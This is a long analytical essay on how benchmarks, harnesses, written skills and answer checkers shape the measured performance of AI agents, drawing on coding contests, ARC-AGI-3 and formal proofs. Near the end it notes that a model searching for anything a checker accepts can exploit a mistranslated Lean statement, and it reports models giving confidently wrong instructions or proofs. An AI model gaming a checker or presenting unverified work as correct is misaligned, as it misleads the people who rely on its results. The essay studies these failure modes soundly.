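A good score on a search benchmark doesn't prove that a model found its answers by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, tested six models without tools on BrowseComp, a popular set of difficult web-research questions. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 percent of them right at least once in four attempts, and the lowest score was 20 percent.

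The researchers then gave agents a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The six models they tested this way averaged 26 percent from memory and 6 percent with the restricted search. The researchers take this as a sign that failed searches pull agents away from answers they already had. That may be right, but a count of correct answers can't distinguish an agent that accepts a false lead from one that finds no evidence and withholds its guess. Withholding a guess would be much less harmful in a hospital or a court.

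The search records give more direct evidence. In more than half of the queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers commissioned 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a software flaw or a minor sports result. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, the 11 models scored between 28 and 43 percent, compared with 51 to 77 percent on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30 percent of each set, so the new questions don't seem harder for people.

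The drop varied widely between models. DeepSeek v3.2 lost only 14 points and moved from last place on BrowseComp to sixth out of 11, while Seed 2.0, which had come first, lost 36. Anyone who picks a research agent by its BrowseComp ranking is therefore selecting partly for what the model remembers. This matters most for work on new or private material, where that memory won't help.

*LiveBrowseComp* treats reliance on memory as a weakness, but the theory of Blum and colleagues suggests that it also makes quick retrieval possible. A model that already suspects the answer can confirm it in one or two searches. Agents settled many BrowseComp questions this way, but usually needed many more steps on the new questions. Using memory to choose where to look is efficient, but an agent may keep its first answer when the documents support a different one.

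An efficient agent would reason briefly when it has probably stored the fact, search when it hasn't, and decline when neither works. To do this, it must judge what it knows before it has the answer. Calderon and colleagues identify the same difficulty in deciding when to reason, since the strongest models needed reasoning to recall 10 to 20 percent of the facts in their test. A designer who can't rely on the model's judgement can impose a simple rule, such as always looking up a price or a dose, which is itself a small piece of encoded knowledge.

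Some facts are neither in a model's weights nor in any document it can reach. A factory foreman may know that one machine jams in humid weather, and a hospital may have an unwritten agreement about which ward takes which patients. More reasoning won't reveal these facts, and retrieval can't find them until someone writes them down.

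## Do hand-built procedures still help strong models?

A model can't deduce a filing deadline, but it may be able to discover a procedure by trial and error. If so, the procedures engineers write for today's models should become less useful as models improve, much as "The Bitter Lesson" predicts. Most of the evidence comes from programming contests and unfamiliar computer games, and some comes from written instructions for professional work.

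### Programming contests with and without a pipeline

The best-known comparison is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (early 2025), in which OpenAI tested its models on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks with different input limits, each worth part of the points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and hidden tests determine how many points each program gets.

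OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. Engineers also designed a pipeline for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and sample 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write generators of random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the rules. Keep 256 inputs that pass at least 75 percent of the validators.
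3. Run all the programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. Rank the clusters. A cluster's score is the average score of its programs, which depends on a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public tests. Each submission from a cluster lowers its score.
5. Submit the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. Once a subtask is solved, use its outputs to reject programs for larger subtasks that include it.

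Clustering, like voting, works because correct programs agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. The penalty for repeated submissions keeps the system from using up its attempts on one common mistake.

The pipeline encodes the contest's rules and a procedure for using 50 submissions well, but no algorithms for solving the problems. The engineers tuned the pipeline's weights by simulating earlier IOI contests.

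With this pipeline, o1-ioi scored 213 points, better than about half the contestants. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had therefore already written programs worth 362 points, but the pipeline gained only about a quarter of the points between random selection and that total.

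OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess players are rated. The original o1 reached a rating of 1673, and the extra training raised this to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the complete pipeline, which added clustering and ranking, raised it to 2214. The public-test filter therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained from selection.

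OpenAI then tested o3, a newer model, without the pipeline. It reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces and scored 395.64 points on the IOI problems, again with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI gave o3 each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

The o3 model was in effect doing part of the pipeline's work itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two on small inputs. OpenAI attributes this step, which nobody had programmed, to reinforcement learning, and concludes that such learned strategies made the hand-built pipeline unnecessary.

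The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because o3 had also received more training than o1-ioi. The o3 version tested on the IOI was newer than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data. A clean test would have compared o3 with and without the pipeline, but OpenAI reported results only without it. The results show that a better model without the pipeline beat a weaker model with it, but the pipeline might still have raised o3's score.

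### A pipeline for a stronger model

Later work suggests that it might have. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, returned to specialised training and a hand-designed procedure, which they call GenCorrect. It runs for five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem.
2. The harness compiles them, sorts them into ten groups by similarity and submits one program from each.
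3. The contest system returns a score for every subtask.
4. The harness gives the model these scores and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works, target what is missing and keep some variety. The next round starts from there.

Ten submissions in each of five rounds make 50, the IOI limit. The researchers measured what each stage contributed for a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438 points:

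| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 |
| After training on a stronger model's solutions, one attempt | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

Training more than doubled the small model's score, and the procedure then added another 177 points. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much larger model, scored 304 with one attempt after its own specialised training, barely ahead of the small model, but reached 502 after five rounds. In this case the procedure helped the stronger model more, probably because that model wrote better candidates and made better use of the feedback.

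GenCorrect gained less at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where programs earn no partial credit. Over five rounds, the small model improved from 8.6 to 9.4 problems solved out of 12, and the large one from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail result gives the model too little information to improve on. The benefit of the same procedure can therefore vary widely with the feedback available.

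They also ran a version of the large model during IOI 2026, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361 and the best human score of 498. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It had the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, but used up to 760 processors at once.

For this run the team added some contest-specific steps. In the last round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and the harness ranked them on test inputs the model had generated, much as o1-ioi's pipeline did. Afterwards the team ran the standard procedure five times on the same problems. Those runs averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score is well within what the standard procedure can produce. The extra steps may therefore have added nothing, although the general loop of trying, getting a score and revising clearly helped.

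GenCorrect also dropped one of o1-ioi's hand-built procedures. It shows the model all the subtasks at once and lets it choose which to work on, so it needs far fewer programs.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 games that Lehmann and Vahdati used don't come with a full problem statement, as contest problems do. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. People can solve all the games without preparation.

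If a fairly good first-time human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that finishes the first two at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20 percent.

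Only moves in the game count as actions. A system may reason or run programs between moves without limit, so trial and error in the game lowers its score but search between moves does not.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had also hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1 percent with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 percent both with and without the harness.

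The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls, since it nearly mastered TR87 once it had the right strategy. But the foundation also concluded that harnesses succeed only on the games their designers have seen, and it excluded specially designed harnesses from its official leaderboard.

That second conclusion is too strong for this example, because the harness transferred to at least one game, TR87, outside the three the researchers had worked on. The example suggests instead that a procedure can be decisive or worthless depending on whether its assumptions hold in a given game, and that its designers can't easily tell in advance which games will suit it.

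The foundation's reason for the exclusion is still good: it wanted to measure the model's ability to handle something new, and a harness may instead contain the designer's solution. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Like the rook-and-king table, the program works perfectly on the cases it covers but does not work on any others.

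### What changed Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent?

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark. Its score depended heavily on the harness, though neither of the two harnesses in the official test was built for these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 games that are not public, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
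|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, it keeps any notes the model writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it uses compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation so the model can keep using them.

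Neither feature includes any knowledge of the games, and the adapter contains no instructions on what a wall looks like, when to explore or how to recognise a goal. The same features would work in a long programming session. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent therefore came from general context management and is not evidence that encoded domain knowledge helps.

The adapter does preserve another kind of knowledge, which is what the model has worked out during the game. Astra might conclude after several moves that a blue block slides until it hits something. If it doesn't record that conclusion in its notes, the standard harness discards it, and the model has to work it out again or repeat the experiment. Newell's Soar saved what it had worked out for a similar reason. On the attempts where both harnesses solved the game, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and took less than a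 third of the time.

Reasoning effort mattered much less than memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores in that harness, which were 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol.

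OpenAI had already seen the effect with Sol and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's tripled score was still far below Astra's, so the newer model was also much better at the games.

Astra encoded some knowledge itself as it played, writing notes in a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra wrote these tools for a game it had just encountered, work that an engineer in 2024 might have done by hand.

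### A rule the agent already knew

A procedure may also help by making an agent use information it already has. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, using OpenAI's Codex coding agent with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

His general agent used the same prompts and tools for every kind of task. A specialised agent, built for ARC-AGI-3, sorted its observations by level and attempt, followed a fixed policy for restarting games, and had to keep a written model of each game's rules. These procedures did not include any game's rules or solutions. The general agent had the same description of how levels and restarts worked, and could organise its files the same way.

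The specialised agent still did better with both models. To find out why, Rodionov stopped letting the general agent restart levels itself. The task description already included an instruction to restart a level after losing and to avoid restarting otherwise. In the new version, the agent had to stop and report that it had lost, and a script then restarted the level.

| Model and effort | General agent | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent | Share of gap recovered |
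|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 34% |

The script recovered between 34 and 60 percent of the specialised agent's advantage without adding any new facts. The agent could read the rule, but evidently it did not always follow it, or following it made the rest of its play worse.

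Extra computation could also explain the improvement. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, scripted restarts tripled token use, so the agent may have improved simply because it worked for longer. This is less likely for Sol at extra-high effort, where the score rose by seven points and token use by only 11 percent. Rodionov does not claim to separate the effect of the restarts from that of the extra computation, which is hard to do because an agent that reaches more levels also has more to do.

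The table can support opposite conclusions about whether stronger models need such help. The specialised agent's lead over the general one shrank from 18 points to 7 as the models improved, but the general agent also had much less left to gain. The specialised procedures removed 28 percent of its shortfall from a perfect score with the weakest combination and 76 percent with the strongest, so they became more valuable to a user who cares about the remaining failures.

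Choosing a better model still had a larger effect than choosing a better procedure. Rodionov's simplest general agent scored 89.6 with Sol at maximum effort, while the specialised agent with GPT-5.5 scored 71.1 at best and used four times as many tokens. All the games were public, so developers could study them, and the specialised agent would probably score lower on private games.

Even the "general agent" in the table includes a small procedural change. Rodionov told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A script responded to each report only by reminding the agent of its goal. This raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points compared with an agent told to keep going until it finished. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but made no consistent difference on command-line tasks.

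More information did not always help. Rodionov let some agents practise on seven tutorial mazes before the scored maze. With this practice, agents using GPT-5.5 did worse, while agents using Sol at extra-high effort did better.

### Harnesses written by models

If models can discover good procedures, they should be able to write their own harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, in three independent runs each. In every run, a model wrote a complete program for playing ARC-AGI-3, and the program then called the same model to play. The model had two chances to revise the program, each after receiving its code, scores and a record of play from five development games. Nobody edited the code or gave advice.

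The harnesses ranged from nearly useless to almost perfect. The revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five development games but by only 2.80 on the twenty held-out games. The 95 percent interval for the held-out gain is −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a useful gain or nothing. Of the 27 harnesses, 15 improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse.

In one run, Sol changed how its harness rationed actions and stored information about the game, and its held-out score rose from 29 to 54 at about the same cost. In another, it replaced one continuing chain of responses with separate calls and a limited memory. That cut the cost per game by more than three-quarters, but the score halved.

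The models also never kept an existing version, though they could have. All 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Keeping whichever version had done best on the development games would have raised the average held-out gain to 4.53 points and reduced the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test. Still, the result suggests that the models were better at producing changes than at judging whether to keep them.

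Harnesses built with human guidance did much better. Tycho, one such system, scored 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5, whereas the harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself at the same effort averaged 40 on twenty of those games. Besides human skill, there were two other differences. Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose among versions, and Tycho called the model hundreds of times per game, compared with 14 to 18 times for the self-written harnesses. GPT-6 Astra needed less human help, since its self-written harnesses scored between 93 and 98.

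Two smaller models played no better with good harnesses written by Sol. Sol itself scored close to zero with harnesses written by Sonnet, a weaker Claude model. These results suggest that either the procedure or the model using it can limit performance.

Rewriting a harness takes a lot of computation, which the system could instead spend on retrying the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with equal budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2 percent of the tasks, averaged over three models. Making five independent attempts and letting the model pick one raised this to 72.3 percent. Five rounds of rewriting the harness solved 67.4 percent, slightly less than the single attempt.

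On ARC-AGI-3, however, rewriting the harness while working on a particular game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80 percent. Wang and colleagues think this is because the games are long and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. Their finding is compatible with the small gains Lehmann and Vahdati measured, because Wang and colleagues let the system adapt to the game it was about to be scored on. Learning a procedure for one game seems to be much easier than learning one that also works on another.

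### Written skills for professional work

Most work that people want agents to do has established procedures, unlike a contest or a new game. People have begun to write these procedures down as "skills". A skill is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference files, that an agent can open when needed. About two million skills were in circulation by spring 2026.

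*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such skills help. It covers 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. Each agent attempted each task with and without skills written by people, and a fixed set of tests checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

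Every combination improved. GPT-5.5, the strongest model when tested without skills, gained 16 points in one harness and 20 in another, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest, gained only four. A model evidently needs some ability to use instructions to benefit much from skills. Among models with that ability, the benefit did not steadily shrink as models got better, though the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

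The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary work. Contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks, and the project rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. This is sensible for a test of skills, but it removes many tasks where a skill would not have helped. The researchers also did not compare the skills with other text of the same length, so some of the gain could come simply from giving the model more context.

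Gains were largest in natural science, at 29 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 10, with software engineering at 12. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to what models already know, since training data contains much code and mathematics but less about, for example, processing scientific signals. On one intrusion-detection task, skills raised the pass rate from zero to 81.5 percent.

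The researchers examined the ten tasks that gained most and found that the skills contained working scripts with good default settings, the right data sources and their quirks, and the file format the tests required. Several of these are facts an agent can't deduce, so part of the gain attributed to procedures came from supplying missing information, just as part of Dendral's gain came from new measurements.

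This may also help explain why models gained nothing from writing their own skills, since a model that writes down what it already knows adds no outside information. With three of the combinations, the researchers had the agent write a set of skills and then solve the task using only those. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18 to 25 points on the same combinations.

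That doesn't explain why the scores fell. The researchers found that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. The first two problems have more to do with how the experiment worked than with the quality of the instructions. Neither edition of the benchmark showed a benefit, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *SoK* (2026) quotes a loss of only 1.3 points from the earlier edition, which used fewer agents and a somewhat different set of tasks. As *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, some tasks that appear in both editions also changed, so their results are not directly comparable.

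Yet o3 invented a useful way to check its programs, and Astra wrote its own tools for a maze. Both did this while working on a problem, when they could run the code and see it fail. The agents in SkillsBench wrote general instructions in advance, which is closer to what Lehmann and Vahdati's models did when revising a harness for games they had not seen. Models seem good at inventing procedures they can test immediately, but much less reliable at writing them for later use.

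Human-written skills can do harm too, and they lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than about seven points. Typically, the skill called for an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, replaced a better approach that the model would have used, or had the model use software it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues trace these failures to instructions that give one correct method without the conditions under which it applies. Zuidema's rule about pointless rook moves had the same defect.

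Shorter instructions helped much more than comprehensive ones. Compact and standard-length skills added 19 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10. These comparisons are across different tasks, and harder tasks may need longer instructions, so length may not fully explain the difference.

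In SkillsBench, the agent also starts with a small folder of relevant skills, and usually opens them. In practice, an agent may have to find the right skill among thousands. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes a test on 84 of the same tasks, using a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance fell substantially when the agents had to decide whether to load a skill, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills, even though the right ones were available throughout.

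## How much depends on having a reliable checker?

A written skill describes how to do a task, while a checker only tests the result. A checker is still encoded knowledge, because someone had to specify what counts as correct. Search can often make up for the lack of a written skill by using more computation, but it still needs a way to identify the right answers.

### Sampling until something passes

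Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt (*p* = 0.01) and makes 500 independent attempts (*k* = 500), the chance that at least one answer is right is about 99 percent, and a perfect checker would find it.

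A checker might instead accept every correct answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and all of them pass, along with 198 of the 9,900 wrong answers. Only 100 of the 298 accepted answers are right, or about 34 percent. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same. A system that stops at the first accepted answer will usually stop within a hundred attempts, and a budget of five million would leave its accuracy at 34 percent.

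If *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with:

| Chance of being right on one attempt | *f* = 20% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |

A checker with *f* = 2% multiplies the odds of being right by 50, whatever they were. That is 5.6 bits in the accounting used for Levin search, while a model that is right one time in a hundred needs 6.6 bits to reach even odds. A second checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would raise the chance of being right from 34 percent to 96 percent, but running the same tests again would add nothing.

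Voting among the answers that pass the checker can also help. In five hundred attempts, about five right answers and ten wrong ones would pass. If the question has one numerical answer, the five right answers agree, and they win the vote unless enough of the wrong ones agree with each other. Proofs and essays are harder to compare. For programs, o1-ioi's pipeline had to group candidates by their outputs to get a similar effect.

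A checker can also reject right answers. If it never accepts a wrong answer, these mistakes only slow the system down, because it can keep sampling until the checker accepts a right one. Designers can therefore often choose a strict checker over a lenient one and use more computation to make up for the right answers it rejects.

### Weak tests and weak models

Software tests are a familiar imperfect checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few tests each. They used these tests as the checker and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of both sets.

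Weaker models passed the tests less often, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several weak models, the programs that passed were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so resampling against those tests could not have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, however many samples were drawn.

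More attempts can make a system worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the checker, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even though the score ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

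This seems odd, since each attempt has the same chance of error as the one before. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Take 80 easy tasks that a model always gets right and 20 hard ones on which it is right 1 percent of the time, with a checker that passes 2 percent of wrong answers:

1. After one attempt at each task, the system has about 80 right programs and less than half a wrong one, on average. With a penalty of 4, it scores about 79.
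2. It has now finished the easy tasks, so all further attempts go to the hard ones.
3. After 200 attempts, nearly every hard task has an accepted program, but about 13 of the 20 are wrong. The system has gained six or seven right programs and its score has fallen to about 34.

The experiment used models from 2024 and tests with limited coverage, so its figures are a poor guide to how current models perform. In some model families the error rate rose only slowly with more attempts, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also did not let models write extra tests, as o3 later did when it compared its programs with slower, simpler versions. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, and it applies to any method that resamples until an imperfect checker accepts an answer. Ordinary software projects may be worse off than the benchmarks, since they rarely have tests for unwritten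 code.

### Engines and proof checkers

Mathematics has checkers that come close to *f* = 0. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems, used a deduction engine with rules such as "if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the opposite angles". Like the expert system R1, the engine uses forward chaining. If the rules are sound, anything it derives is true, so a derivation that reaches the goal is already a proof.

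The engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. To prove the rule about equal sides from more basic ones, for example, one can add the midpoint of the third side and compare the two halves of the triangle. There are endless possible additions, so a language model proposes one and the engine starts again. The model has the same role as move ordering in alpha-beta search. A bad proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the proof's correctness depends only on the engine.

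These rules cover only geometry, whereas Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in almost any branch of mathematics so that a computer can check every step. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a small program called the kernel does the final checking. People need to trust only the kernel, however long or strange the proof is.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, combined Lean with the method behind AlphaZero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its parts:

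1. A language model, the formaliser, translates problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean.
2. A separate network, the solver, works on the translated problem. Its position is the current goal together with the facts proved so far, and its moves are tactics, which are commands that carry out a step of a proof.
3. Lean checks the result. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.
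4. Training adjusts the solver towards the moves that led to proofs.

Lean thus plays the role that the rules of chess played for AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), automatic translation produced about 80 million practice problems. Mistakes in translation mattered little, because the system could still practice by proving a mistranslated problem.

For a hard target problem, AlphaProof could also generate variants and train on those before trying again. This form of search takes a lot of compute, since the system changes its own weights to answer one question. It works because Lean can check proofs of the variants without human help. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the system did not have to translate them correctly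 itself.

### Gold medals without a proof checker

A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level, writing their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, stressed that OpenAI's model used no tools, which rules out a proof checker. It did use a lot of test-time compute. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a remark from OpenAI that the model thinks for hours, whereas o1 thought for seconds.

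Google still used some encoded knowledge. It gave its Gemini model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions, along with extra thinking time, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. This is little help compared with a deduction engine. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's core team of three people spent two months on the final push and avoided specialised mathematical tools.

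This is the best evidence that a system can do without a formal checker while it works. The models had to check their own arguments using what they had learned in training about valid proofs, and people graded the results afterwards. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which its developers described to Scientific American as a step towards fewer confident errors. This is a good sign, but one abstention in one contest is little evidence of how reliable the model's judgement is.

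Olympiads, unlike research, also have expert graders who already know the solutions. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI made that difficulty much larger on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, some on famous open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew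 Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. This is a share of results, not manuscripts, since a family may contain several papers. For the rest, readers had the written argument and OpenAI's warning that some might contain errors.

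The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised fourteen others. Reports differ on who noticed the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems.

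Seventeen corrected or withdrawn papers out of 722 is not an alarming number, and mathematicians often have to repair new proofs. But the total includes only papers whose errors had been found by then, and checking is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

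He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote correct proofs for 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the other 3,700, and that reviewers accepted all the correct proofs and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Then 74 of the 374 selected proofs, about one in five, would be wrong. If the model had instead recognised most of its failures and stopped, the same reviewers would have let through far fewer errors. Without seeing the failures, outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

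Lean proofs avoid this problem because the kernel checks each proof just as strictly however many there are. They are also becoming quicker to produce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's statement that, for the Navier–Stokes result it announced a month earlier, its model took about 88 hours to find a solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions always stay well behaved.

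Human checking can't keep up at that speed. In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The proof was 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided whether they were convinced.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

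*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that checking proofs with the Lean kernel completely eliminates hallucination. That is fair for the steps of a proof, but someone has to translate the intended question into Lean, and the kernel can't check that translation. If the translation is wrong, the kernel will still accept a correct proof of the mistranslated statement.

Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, shows how small a translation mistake can be. It holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless translator might write that for every even *n* greater than 2 there are primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. This is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 10 equals 0. Choosing *p* = *q* = 2 therefore satisfies the condition for every such *n*. Lean would correctly certify this one-line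 proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

A model that searches for anything the checker accepts may find such a gap without looking for it. A person has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less work than reading the proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss one of the largest claims in the October release, which excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. The paper making this claim is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's public library, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

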